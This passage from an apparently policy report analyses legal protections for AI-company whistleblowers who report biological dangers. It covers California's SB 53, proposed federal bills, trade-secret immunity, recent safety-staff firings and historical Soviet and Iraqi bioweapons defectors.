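The employee must first show that they made a protected report, that the company then acted against them, for example by firing or demoting them, and that the report was a "contributing factor" in that action. They only have to show that this is more likely than not. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report. In California, this standard means "highly probable".

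SB 53 takes this test almost word for word from section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, which governs claims under section 1102.5. Justice Kruger (2022) explained the older provision for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's stores. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to PPG's anonymous ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually stopped the practice, but left the supervisor in charge of Lawson. Some months later it fired Lawson for failing to meet the goals of a performance plan.

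A federal judge rejected Lawson's claim because he could not show that PPG's complaints about his work were a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he did not have to show this. A company can have a genuine reason to fire someone and still be liable if retaliation also contributed. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated. It confirmed that employees must prove retaliatory intent, and that a company can win before trial if it has strong enough evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

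Suppose the company in the running example fires the researcher three weeks after the letter to the Attorney General, citing a breach of its information-handling policy. The researcher does not have to prove that the company invented the breach. A message in which a manager complains about the letter might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the company. The company's best evidence would then be that it had fired other people for the same breach. If it had usually only warned people, its defence would be much weaker.

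### What the employee can win

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, advises employers that covered employees can sue for damages, an injunction and attorney's fees. SB 53's whistleblower section lists attorney's fees and injunctions but not damages. California already allows private suits for damages over retaliation under section 1102.5, and SB 53 leaves that right in place. An employee who has reported both a violation and a danger can therefore sue under both laws, which is another reason to include any violation in the report.

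An injunction can come much sooner than damages, which may take years. According to the text on FindLaw, a court must grant "appropriate" relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules. When deciding on temporary relief, the judge must also consider whether the company's action would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order might put the researcher back on the payroll. It stays in force while the company appeals, but it cannot stop the company from disciplining the researcher for something unrelated.

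The court can make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. Employees who lose will probably have to pay their own lawyers, unless the lawyers agreed to work for free or for a share of any award.

According to LawAI, California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer that retaliates up to $10,000 per violation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. LawAI calls the fine "meagre" beside the $1 million cap for other SB 53 violations. A company could therefore face a penalty 100 times as large for making a false safety statement as for firing the person who exposed it.

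LawAI itself replies that a lawsuit by the whistleblower could deter retaliation where the fine does not. This is plausible because pay at AI companies is high. The equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked in 2024 was worth nearly $2 million, about 200 times the maximum fine, and an employee who lost a similar sum through an unlawful dismissal could try to recover it as damages. A large developer could afford those damages too, but it might worry more about having to give the employee's lawyers its internal messages about a model release. The threat of a lawsuit is much weaker if the employee has little money or evidence, or a visa that depends on the job.

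### Contract terms that SB 53 bars, and the pressure that remains

SB 53 bars frontier developers from adopting or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making the reports the law protects. A confidentiality agreement, even one signed before the law existed, therefore cannot stop a covered researcher from making a protected report to the Attorney General. Developers also may not sign contracts that stop covered employees from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5.

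The company must tell covered employees about these rights, either through notices at work or through a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges. Without this information, an employee who has read only the confidentiality agreement could easily think it forbids all outside reports.

The rest of the agreement still applies and can restrict conversations with journalists, friends at other companies and outside safety organisations. SB 53's ban does not help contracted red-teamers, and its definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees, although companies tend to ask for non-disparagement agreements when people leave. A former employee who has signed one has a good argument that it cannot block a report to the authorities about a crime or other violation. The argument is less certain if the report is about a danger that breaks no law, and a public warning would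 be riskier still.

Equity can keep people quiet without any gag clause. Employees usually lose unvested shares when they leave, and a private company often controls when staff can sell shares they already own. Cancelling an employee's shares because of a protected report would probably count as retaliation. It would be harder to prove that a smaller grant the following year was a punishment, since managers have wide discretion over such awards.

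SB 53 does not mention arbitration. An employee who agreed to private arbitration when hired may have to bring a retaliation claim before an arbitrator, without a jury or, usually, a public record. California could not easily have banned such clauses, because federal law generally requires courts to enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues argue that companies use these clauses to keep disputes out of view. The federal bills would bar them for AI whistleblowers. Privacy does help in a biological case, because hazardous details are less likely to reach a public court file. An employee's arbitration clause does not bind the Attorney General, who can still sue the company over a false statement.

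### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

A company might also claim that a report revealed its trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished evaluation methods could qualify, and perhaps the results too.

Since 2016, section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code (Government Publishing Office, *Exceptions to prohibitions*) has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. They must disclose it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". In *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation*, Wallerstein and Stabile report that a court has applied the immunity to a state-law claim.

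The immunity also covers trade secrets in court documents filed under seal. An employee who sues for retaliation can give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. Employers' confidentiality agreements must mention the immunity or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer whose agreement with an employee does neither cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) or attorney's fees if it sues that employee under the federal trade-secret statute.

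Contractors and consultants have the same immunity, according to the Government Publishing Office's text. A contracted red-teamer who tells the Attorney General about a false safety statement can therefore defeat a trade-secret claim, but California law does not stop the company from ending the contract.

The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so it may not cover trade secrets in an SB 53 report that describes only a danger. The researcher's letter also alleges a false statement, so it should qualify. Without that allegation, the researcher could argue that a trade-secret suit was illegal retaliation, but a court would have to agree. It is safer to leave trade secrets out of a report that describes only a danger.

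Section 1833(b) also does not cover disclosures to journalists or private evaluation organisations. It offers immunity only from trade-secret claims, so a company could still sue for breach of contract or unauthorised access to its computers.

### Why copying files is riskier than describing them

The immunity protects some disclosures but does not excuse "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". Courts have been wary of employees who take documents in bulk. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a ruling that an employee had breached her confidentiality agreement by copying almost 11 gigabytes of company data while preparing a fraud case. The court did not decide whether to allow an exception for whistleblowers, but said that anyone claiming one would have to justify why taking the documents was reasonably necessary.

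The trade-secret immunity does not always end a case quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He argued that section 1833(b) protected him. A federal judge in Massachusetts let the case continue because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he had used them. The judge also ordered him to hand over the documents.

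An employee is in a better position if they take a few relevant records they already have permission to read, and give them only to a lawyer or an official. Even then, they should talk to a lawyer before copying anything.

A model's hazardous biological answers are among the worst things for an employee to take. The company already holds them and the Attorney General can subpoena them, so the employee would struggle to show that copying them was necessary. Copying them also gives the company a strong defence to a retaliation claim, because almost any employer could persuade a court that it would have fired someone for taking home material that might help make a weapon, even if that person had never written to the Attorney General. A court can order the employee to return the files, but nobody could be sure that no copies remained.

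An employee who fears the company will delete the records is better off having a lawyer or the Attorney General's office demand that the company preserve them. If the company destroys records after such a demand, it risks penalties in court and makes itself look guilty.

### Classified and export-controlled information

Some biological evaluations may draw on classified information, for example when a government agency helps design the test. Neither SB 53 nor the trade-secret immunity allows an employee to give classified information to someone who lacks the required clearance or a need to know it. Most staff at the California Attorney General's office and most private lawyers probably fall into this group. An unauthorised disclosure can be a crime even if the employee meant to protect the public.

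If a test is classified, its conclusion may be too, so an employee who leaves out the technical detail still cannot assume that "the model gave expert-level help with a restricted step" is safe to repeat. Reports about classified work usually go to the inspector general of the agency responsible for it, and federal law also sets out procedures for reaching the congressional intelligence committees. A lawyer with a security clearance can advise on which route applies, and the employee can look for such a lawyer without describing the concern.

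Export controls cause a different problem, because they can apply to unclassified information. US rules restrict some technology for producing listed pathogens and toxins, and sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A whistleblower could therefore need a licence to give a model's detailed answers to the EU AI Office, or to a lawyer who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The maximum sentence for a wilful violation is 20 years in prison. The rules generally exempt published information, but it is less clear how they treat an unpublished answer that combines and corrects published facts. A first report without hazardous biological detail should rarely require a licence.

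### Recent disputes over dismissals

Several AI safety staff have lost their jobs since shortly before SB 53 passed. None of the disputes is mainly about biology, but one involves warnings about weapons of mass destruction. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, sued the company and its parent SpaceX in a California court in June 2026. Kim says he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from fomenting discrimination to proliferating such weapons. According to the suit, Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but co-founder Jimmy Ba resisted it and fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

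SB 53 took effect in January 2026, too late to apply to Kim, whose suit alleges retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. That may be why the complaint describes the danger in terms of unlawful acts. The companies could argue that section 1102.5 protects reports of violations, and that Kim was predicting future ones. Under SB 53, a covered employee whose warning about weapons was specific enough would not need to identify an unlawful act.

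In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. That may be too pessimistic for California employees who reported a violation, because under *Lawson* they do not have to disprove the company's explanation.

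The largest dispute began on 1 October, when news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and says OpenAI told him, orally but never in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR.

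Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, she says that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive email by mistake. In a joint letter, the three deny leaking to the press and say that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

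OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. An internal memo said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company has not said publicly which policies they broke or what information they mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treated them as it would have treated anyone else.

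The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that all three had been posting about AI safety in the weeks before they were fired. In September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. His comment suggests that OpenAI tolerated criticism at the time, but the three employees' posts also gave it a possible motive to retaliate.

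SB 53 might not protect the three dismissed employees even if their account is entirely accurate. The law does not protect reports to METR, because it is a private organisation, or posts on social media. The three would need to show that they had raised a concern with managers or the authorities, that the concern met SB 53's definitions, and that it contributed to their dismissals. Safety staff who work with outside evaluators should therefore get written permission for what they share, and separately report any serious concern to a recipient the law covers.

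The effect on other staff is the same whichever side is right. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. A biosecurity researcher who has watched colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an approved auditor may hesitate to contact the Attorney General, even though SB 53 protects that report much more clearly.

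## Proposed federal protection for AI whistleblowers

A federal law could protect AI staff in every state, including the contractors whom SB 53 leaves out. Congress had four relevant proposals before it in 2026, but only two would protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. None of the four appears to have become law by early December. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

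### What staff could report under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats as co-sponsors. It went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which does not appear to have acted on it.

The bill would bar employers from punishing people for reporting an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". The U.S. Senate's text defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law related to AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". The danger can be to public safety, public health or national security, and can come from developing, deploying or using AI.

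An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. An engineer who found that outsiders could copy the weights of a model with no safeguards could report this without showing what a thief might do with the model. A filter that fails to block dangerous biology requests does not fit the definition, because the user gets an answer, not the technology. The engineer would have to report the filter problem as a failure to respond to a danger.

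Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of casualties and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so an employee worried about many small attacks could be protected. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" danger for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

The standard still excludes speculative fears. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A whistleblower can easily show that biological misuse would cause serious harm, but showing that it is likely is hard because nobody knows how many users want to make a weapon. The researcher in the running example has good evidence of what the model can do but much less evidence about whether anyone will misuse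 it.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock of LawAI calls the bill the "gold standard" for federal AI whistleblower legislation. The bill's wording requires the employee to report a *failure to respond* to a danger. This is narrower than the descriptions by Bullock and by Sayidali and colleagues, who say the bill protects people who disclose a danger.

The difference between a danger and a failure to respond to it doesn't matter once the company has released the model and denied the result. But suppose the researcher tells a manager about the result on the day it comes in, and the company fires the researcher the next morning. The company could argue that the researcher had no failure to report, because nobody had yet had a chance to respond. SB 53 would protect that first warning. A judge might well read the federal wording broadly, since a narrow reading would protect employees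 only after someone had ignored the danger. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the danger itself to the definition.

### Who the bill protects, and whom they could tell

The bill applies to employers of any size and has no computing threshold, so it would cover the start-up with a small biological model that falls outside SB 53. It excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

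The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, including a billing engineer or a contracted red-teamer. It would also ban retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which could help a former employee whose old company threatens to withhold equity.

Staff of outside evaluation organisations would have weaker protection. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, so it would stop an evaluation organisation from punishing its own staff, but it probably would not stop the developer from ending the organisation's contract.

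Under the bill, people could report inside the company to a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or act. Outside it, they could report to the US Attorney General, an "appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It is unclear whether SB 53 protects reports to Congress, but the bill would. The bill does not limit the agencies to federal ones, so a San Francisco researcher who used the New York Attorney General's portal would probably be protected too.

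As under SB 53, a report to CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, might not be protected, because CAISI is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency. CAISI could therefore be one of the riskier places for the researcher to send the result, even though it is the agency best able to understand it.

The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public. If it had been law in 2024, it would have protected Daniel Kokotajlo for taking his concerns about OpenAI to a Senate committee, but not for giving the public warning he wanted to be free to give.

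The bill also protects only a "lawful act". An employee who gave classified information to someone without clearance, or broke export controls, would lose the protection. Existing federal law gives immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials, but only when reporting a suspected violation of law. The bill counts a failure to respond to danger as an "AI violation" but does not make it illegal. A company could therefore argue that an employee who revealed a trade secret while reporting a lawful danger had acted unlawfully, and so was not protected by the bill.

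### Complaints, remedies and forced arbitration

An employee who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the US Secretary of Labor. The bill uses the same procedure as a law that protects airline whistleblowers. The burden of proof is much the same as under SB 53.

The airline law gives people only 90 days to file a complaint, and the bill does not set a different deadline. An employee who spent four months negotiating a severance agreement could miss the 90-day deadline.

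If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee can sue in federal court, unless the employee caused the delay in bad faith. Either side can request a jury trial. The bill limits the time for suing to six years from the retaliation and three years from when the employee learned the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But the employee has to complain to the department first, so missing the 90-day deadline for that complaint could also prevent a lawsuit.

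An employee who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. A fired researcher who had earned $30,000 a month and won reinstatement after ten months without income would get $600,000 in back pay instead of $300,000. SB 53 itself does not list damages among its remedies.

The bill would override any contract, policy or condition of employment that waives these rights, explicitly including agreements that require arbitration before someone can seek relief. A researcher who had agreed to private arbitration when hired could still go to the Labor Department and then to a jury.

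### No rules for sensitive technical content

The bill has no rules for sending or storing sensitive technical content. It does not create a secure channel, limit which officials can read a report, or exempt reports from public-records requests. If a researcher emailed a model's hazardous answers to every member of Congress, the bill would require only that the act be lawful.

This omission matters more than it would in a law with fewer recipients. Each congressional office largely decides for itself how to handle what whistleblowers send, and few offices are likely to have staff who can recognise hazardous biological detail. A legislator's aide might forward the answers to several outside experts for an explanation.

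Information could also leak through the complaint procedure. The Labor Department would have to notify the employer and everyone else named in a complaint, and under the airline law the notice includes the substance of the supporting evidence. If an employee filed a complaint against three executives and described the model's answers in it, all three could receive that description. The complaint should therefore leave out the same details as the original report.

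Congress could fix much of this without narrowing anyone's protection. It could name an office with secure facilities to receive technical evidence, and let employees tell any other permitted recipient only that the evidence exists.

### The defence-bill amendment

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed Senate amendment 6115, which would add nearly identical protections to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so legislators often attach other proposals to it to get them passed. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. They say it adds protection for contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

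*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two main versions of the defence bill in mid-October. By then the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. Negotiators can drop a provision that one chamber has approved, or add one that neither has voted on.

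It is unclear whether the final bill for fiscal 2027 includes the amendment. Anyone thinking of relying on it should check the enacted text for the terms "AI violation" and "AI security vulnerability", and for the date the section takes effect. They should assume the protection does not exist until they find it in that text.

Another bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026, was on the House's schedule for 30 November, according to Newsroom America. It would not necessarily help a red-teamer contracted by an AI developer, because laws of this kind concern companies that work for the government. Existing federal law already protects employees of government contractors who report to certain officials a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several AI developers have government contracts, so their staff should ask a lawyer about that law.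 A company could, however, dispute whether it covers a danger unrelated to the contract.

### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft

The Great American AI Act is a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Sponsors publish a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

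Section 113 would ban retaliation against employees and contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The remedies, including reinstatement and double back pay, match those in Grassley's bill.

Section 113 would not protect reports of a danger that breaks no law. Bullock argues that it would therefore add little, because state laws, including California's, already protect employees who report violations. That is true for employees, but section 113 would improve protection for contractors in California. For example, it would protect a contracted red-teamer who reported that a company had left a required test result out of its published report.

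According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, section 113 also lacks SB 53's notice of employees' rights and its anonymous internal process. Bullock reported that Trahan's office might be willing to protect reports of danger in a later draft.

### The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section

The two sponsors' next proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), does not cover whistleblowers. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on 23 July 2026, having developed it as part of the wider Great American AI Act framework. The House sent it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action as of September.

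The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has nine sections, covering topics including definitions, regulations, transparency, outside assessments, emergency orders and the bill's effect on state law. None of them bans retaliation or creates a reporting channel for employees.

The bill would nonetheless make an insider's warning more useful by giving a federal official clear power to act on it, which California's Attorney General may lack. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the company had broken no law. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and could last 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

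The bill's reporting system does not suit the researcher's warning. Members of the public could report a critical safety incident in confidence, but a finding that a model *could* help someone make a weapon would not usually count as one. The same is true of reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. Only large developers could use the bill's second channel, which is for reports of catastrophic risk.

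The FRONTIER Act would require officials to limit access to these incident and risk reports to staff with a specific need to know, and to protect them from unauthorised access. Grassley's bill lacks this kind of safeguard. Congress could apply the same rule to whistleblowers' reports.

The largest developers would also have to give licensed outside assessors access to their records and staff. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill would not stop the company from firing a researcher who showed the assessor the evidence. Grassley's bill probably would not protect the researcher either, because the assessor is a private organisation. This is a serious omission, given the dispute over whether OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak for how he communicated with METR.

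### How the proposals compare

The table applies SB 53 and the four proposals to the running example. The columns for the researcher and the red-teamer assume that each person reports the company's false statement to a recipient the law accepts. The next column assumes the researcher reports only the danger.

| Law or proposal | Researcher employed by the company | Contracted red-teamer | Danger that breaks no law | Report to a member of Congress | Remedy |
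|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Yes | No | Yes, if it meets the definition of catastrophic risk | Unclear | Injunction and legal fees, with damages available under section 1102.5 for reporting a violation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the statement breaks federal law or is part of a failure to respond to the danger | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
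| Senate amendment 6115 | Probably the same as the act | Probably the same as the act | Probably the same as the act | Probably yes | Probably the same as the act |
| Great American AI Act draft, section 113 | Yes, if the statement breaks federal AI law | Yes, on the same terms | No | Unclear | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | No | No | None |

Grassley's bill and the amendment give the most protection in nearly every column, but SB 53 is better for a covered employee whose company has not yet had time to respond to the danger. Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state law, so an employee in California could use either law or both.

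### Would the Great American AI Act draft suspend SB 53's protections?

Section 121 of the draft would preempt, or override, some state AI laws for three years. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations for 3 Years* quotes the main clause, which would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still enforce laws about what happens on or after a model's deployment, and laws that apply to every industry.

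SB 53's requirement that large developers write and follow a safety framework fits that description well. The draft's definition of development, which Bullock quotes, covers a developer's acts "with respect to an artificial intelligence model" before deployment, such as training it or deciding whether it meets a safety threshold. SB 53's ban on retaliation does not fit, because firing a researcher is an act with respect to an employee.

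Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way the state could not. SB 53's ban on retaliation should survive a similar test, because a company can obey it without changing how it trains or evaluates a model.

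The sponsors, however, seem to have intended a different result. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the draft would "federalize", and whistleblower protection among the standards that belong at federal level. It promises to preserve labour protections that apply generally, but SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum names SB 53 as one of the laws most exposed to the clause, without separating its whistleblower rules from the rest.

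The ban on retaliation would survive under the better reading of the text. But a dismissed researcher would have to win that argument in court before getting to the facts, and other staff might stay quiet until someone had won it.

If the researcher lost, section 113 would not protect every report that SB 53 now protects. Suppose the company publishes an honest report that its model gives novices expert-level help, then releases the model anyway without breaking any law. SB 53 now protects the researcher who reports that danger to the Attorney General. With SB 53 suspended, the researcher would have no violation to report under section 113 or section 1102.5. The draft preserves claims based on court decisions rather than statutes, including wrongful discharge, but California courts generally require such a claim to rest on a policy already set out in law.

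The loss would fall mainly on California, where, Bullock notes, most of the relevant employees live. California protects reports of public danger through a law specific to frontier developers, while New York and Illinois protect them through general whistleblower laws, which the draft would not affect.

Staff who report violations would lose less protection, because section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code applies to every industry and covers breaches of federal as well as state law. If a federal duty to publish test results replaced California's, a billing engineer could still report a breach of the federal duty under section 1102.5.

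The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is a smaller threat to SB 53's whistleblower rules, although it has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill defines transparency and incident reporting as disclosures or reports *by a developer*, which excludes an employee's warning. SB 53's ban on retaliation therefore falls outside all three areas.

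The clause could still narrow the range of violations staff can report. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the FRONTIER Act bans only knowingly inaccurate or misleading statements in the report that accompanies a model. If the federal rule replaced the state one, a false claim in a blog post might no longer violate either law. The word "new" also makes the clause's effect uncertain, because California could argue that duties it imposed in 2025 are not new.

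### The argument over a single national rule

The bill's sponsors want to replace differing state rules with one standard. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan says this would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive".

A single federal rule would also benefit whistleblowers, because it could give staff in every state the same rights and the same list of recipients for their reports.

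The federal government can also build more expertise than a state can. Bullock argues that it is far more capable of complex technical regulation and is the only body that could realistically manage serious national-security risks. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million now, and let it pay technical experts more than normal government rates. An office with that budget could employ the biologists that a state attorney general's office lacks.

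Bullock supports much of the draft's federal framework but concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written because its preemption clause is too broad. He would accept a one-for-one replacement of state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with federal ones. He is more concerned about the laws that states could not pass over the next three years as models become more capable. For example, if California extended SB 53 to contracted red-teamers, a company could challenge the amendment under the preemption clause.

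The draft could leave California staff with less whistleblower protection than they have now. They would risk losing protection for reporting dangers that break no law, and would get federal protection for reporting violations, which they can already report with protection. Congress could protect whistleblowers nationally and leave state law in place, as Grassley's bill would. If Congress wants to override state transparency rules, it could add one sentence stating that state bans on retaliation remain in force.

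Grassley's bill would still leave some pressure on staff to stay silent. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal, but argue that Congress should borrow more from other federal whistleblower laws. They point to SEC rules, which eventually targeted companies' tactics for buying silence. The SEC can fine a company for a contract clause that discourages staff from reporting, even if the company never enforces it. Grassley's bill would make such a clause unenforceable but sets no penalty for including one. Unlike SB 53, it also doesn't require companies to tell staff about their rights.

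## Whether insider disclosure prevents more harm than it risks

Every law and bill described so far rests on the assumption that insiders' reports do more good than harm. For biological dangers, the evidence consists of a few historical cases, none involving AI, and arguments about how much a leaked report could help an attacker.

### What insiders have revealed about biology

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of the work inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Davis (1999) estimates in *Nuclear Blindness* that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that civilian research never made up much more than 15% of the work at any of its 52 sites. Western governments had grounds for suspicion, including a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory.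 Davis recalls that even after the outbreak, a senior British official called the threat from biological weapons nebulous.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes what followed. Britain quietly shared his account with the United States, and in May 1990 the two countries' ambassadors delivered a confidential protest in Moscow. Soviet officials kept lying to the West and to each other. British and American experts first visited the sites in January 1991, 15 months after the defection, and left more suspicious than when they arrived. Kanatjan Alibekov (now Ken Alibek), a senior deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992. By 1993 Britain and the United States were confident enough to challenge Russia openly.

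The Soviet defectors' disclosures are the best historical evidence that insiders can expose a biological danger that outsiders have underestimated. They also show that a confidential report can lead to action without publicity. Governments had been using Pasechnik's information for three years when The Spectator (1993) became, by its own account, the first in the British press to name him. But the response was slow, and the defectors could describe only part of the programme. Davis wrote in 1999 that the capability of the old Defence Ministry sites remained largely unknown.

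AI companies are easier to check than Soviet laboratories were. Outsiders can question a released model, and a state attorney general can subpoena a company's records. Insiders therefore add the most where outsiders cannot test for themselves, such as with a model in internal use or a result that contradicts a published report. Soviet officials also knew they were making weapons, whereas an AI company may sincerely disagree with its employee about whether a danger exists. Pasechnik's case is little help in settling that kind of disagreement.

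Another insider account, about Iraq, was false. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq had put biological weapons laboratories on trucks. American officials code-named him Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, a 2002 US intelligence estimate relied almost exclusively on his information to conclude that Iraq had biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claims to the United Nations in February 2003, shortly before the United States invaded. Investigators later found no mobile laboratories. In a Guardian interview that Common Dreams (2011) reprinted, al-Janabi admitted that he had made up the story.

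Technical detail made Curveball seem credible. He supplied the material for about 100 reports, and analysts judged the designs he described to be feasible. When images of one site showed a wall across the route the trucks supposedly took, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, writes that the CIA never had direct access to him and worked from translations of German texts. Some CIA officers doubted him before Powell's speech, but Powell did not hear about their doubts.

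Attaching a model's dangerous answers might make an employee's report more believable, but Curveball's case shows that officials can find a detailed account convincing when it is false. Access to the underlying evidence is a better check, and California's Attorney General can get that from the company. The case also shows how caveats disappear as a report passes from office to office. If the researcher in the running example writes that nobody has repeated the test, that caveat needs to stay with the claim when the Attorney General refers the report elsewhere.

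Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, was a more reliable Iraqi insider. After he defected in August 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made large quantities of biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors had already confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that the country had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. The inspectors could therefore check an insider's claims against physical evidence, which American analysts never had for the trucks.

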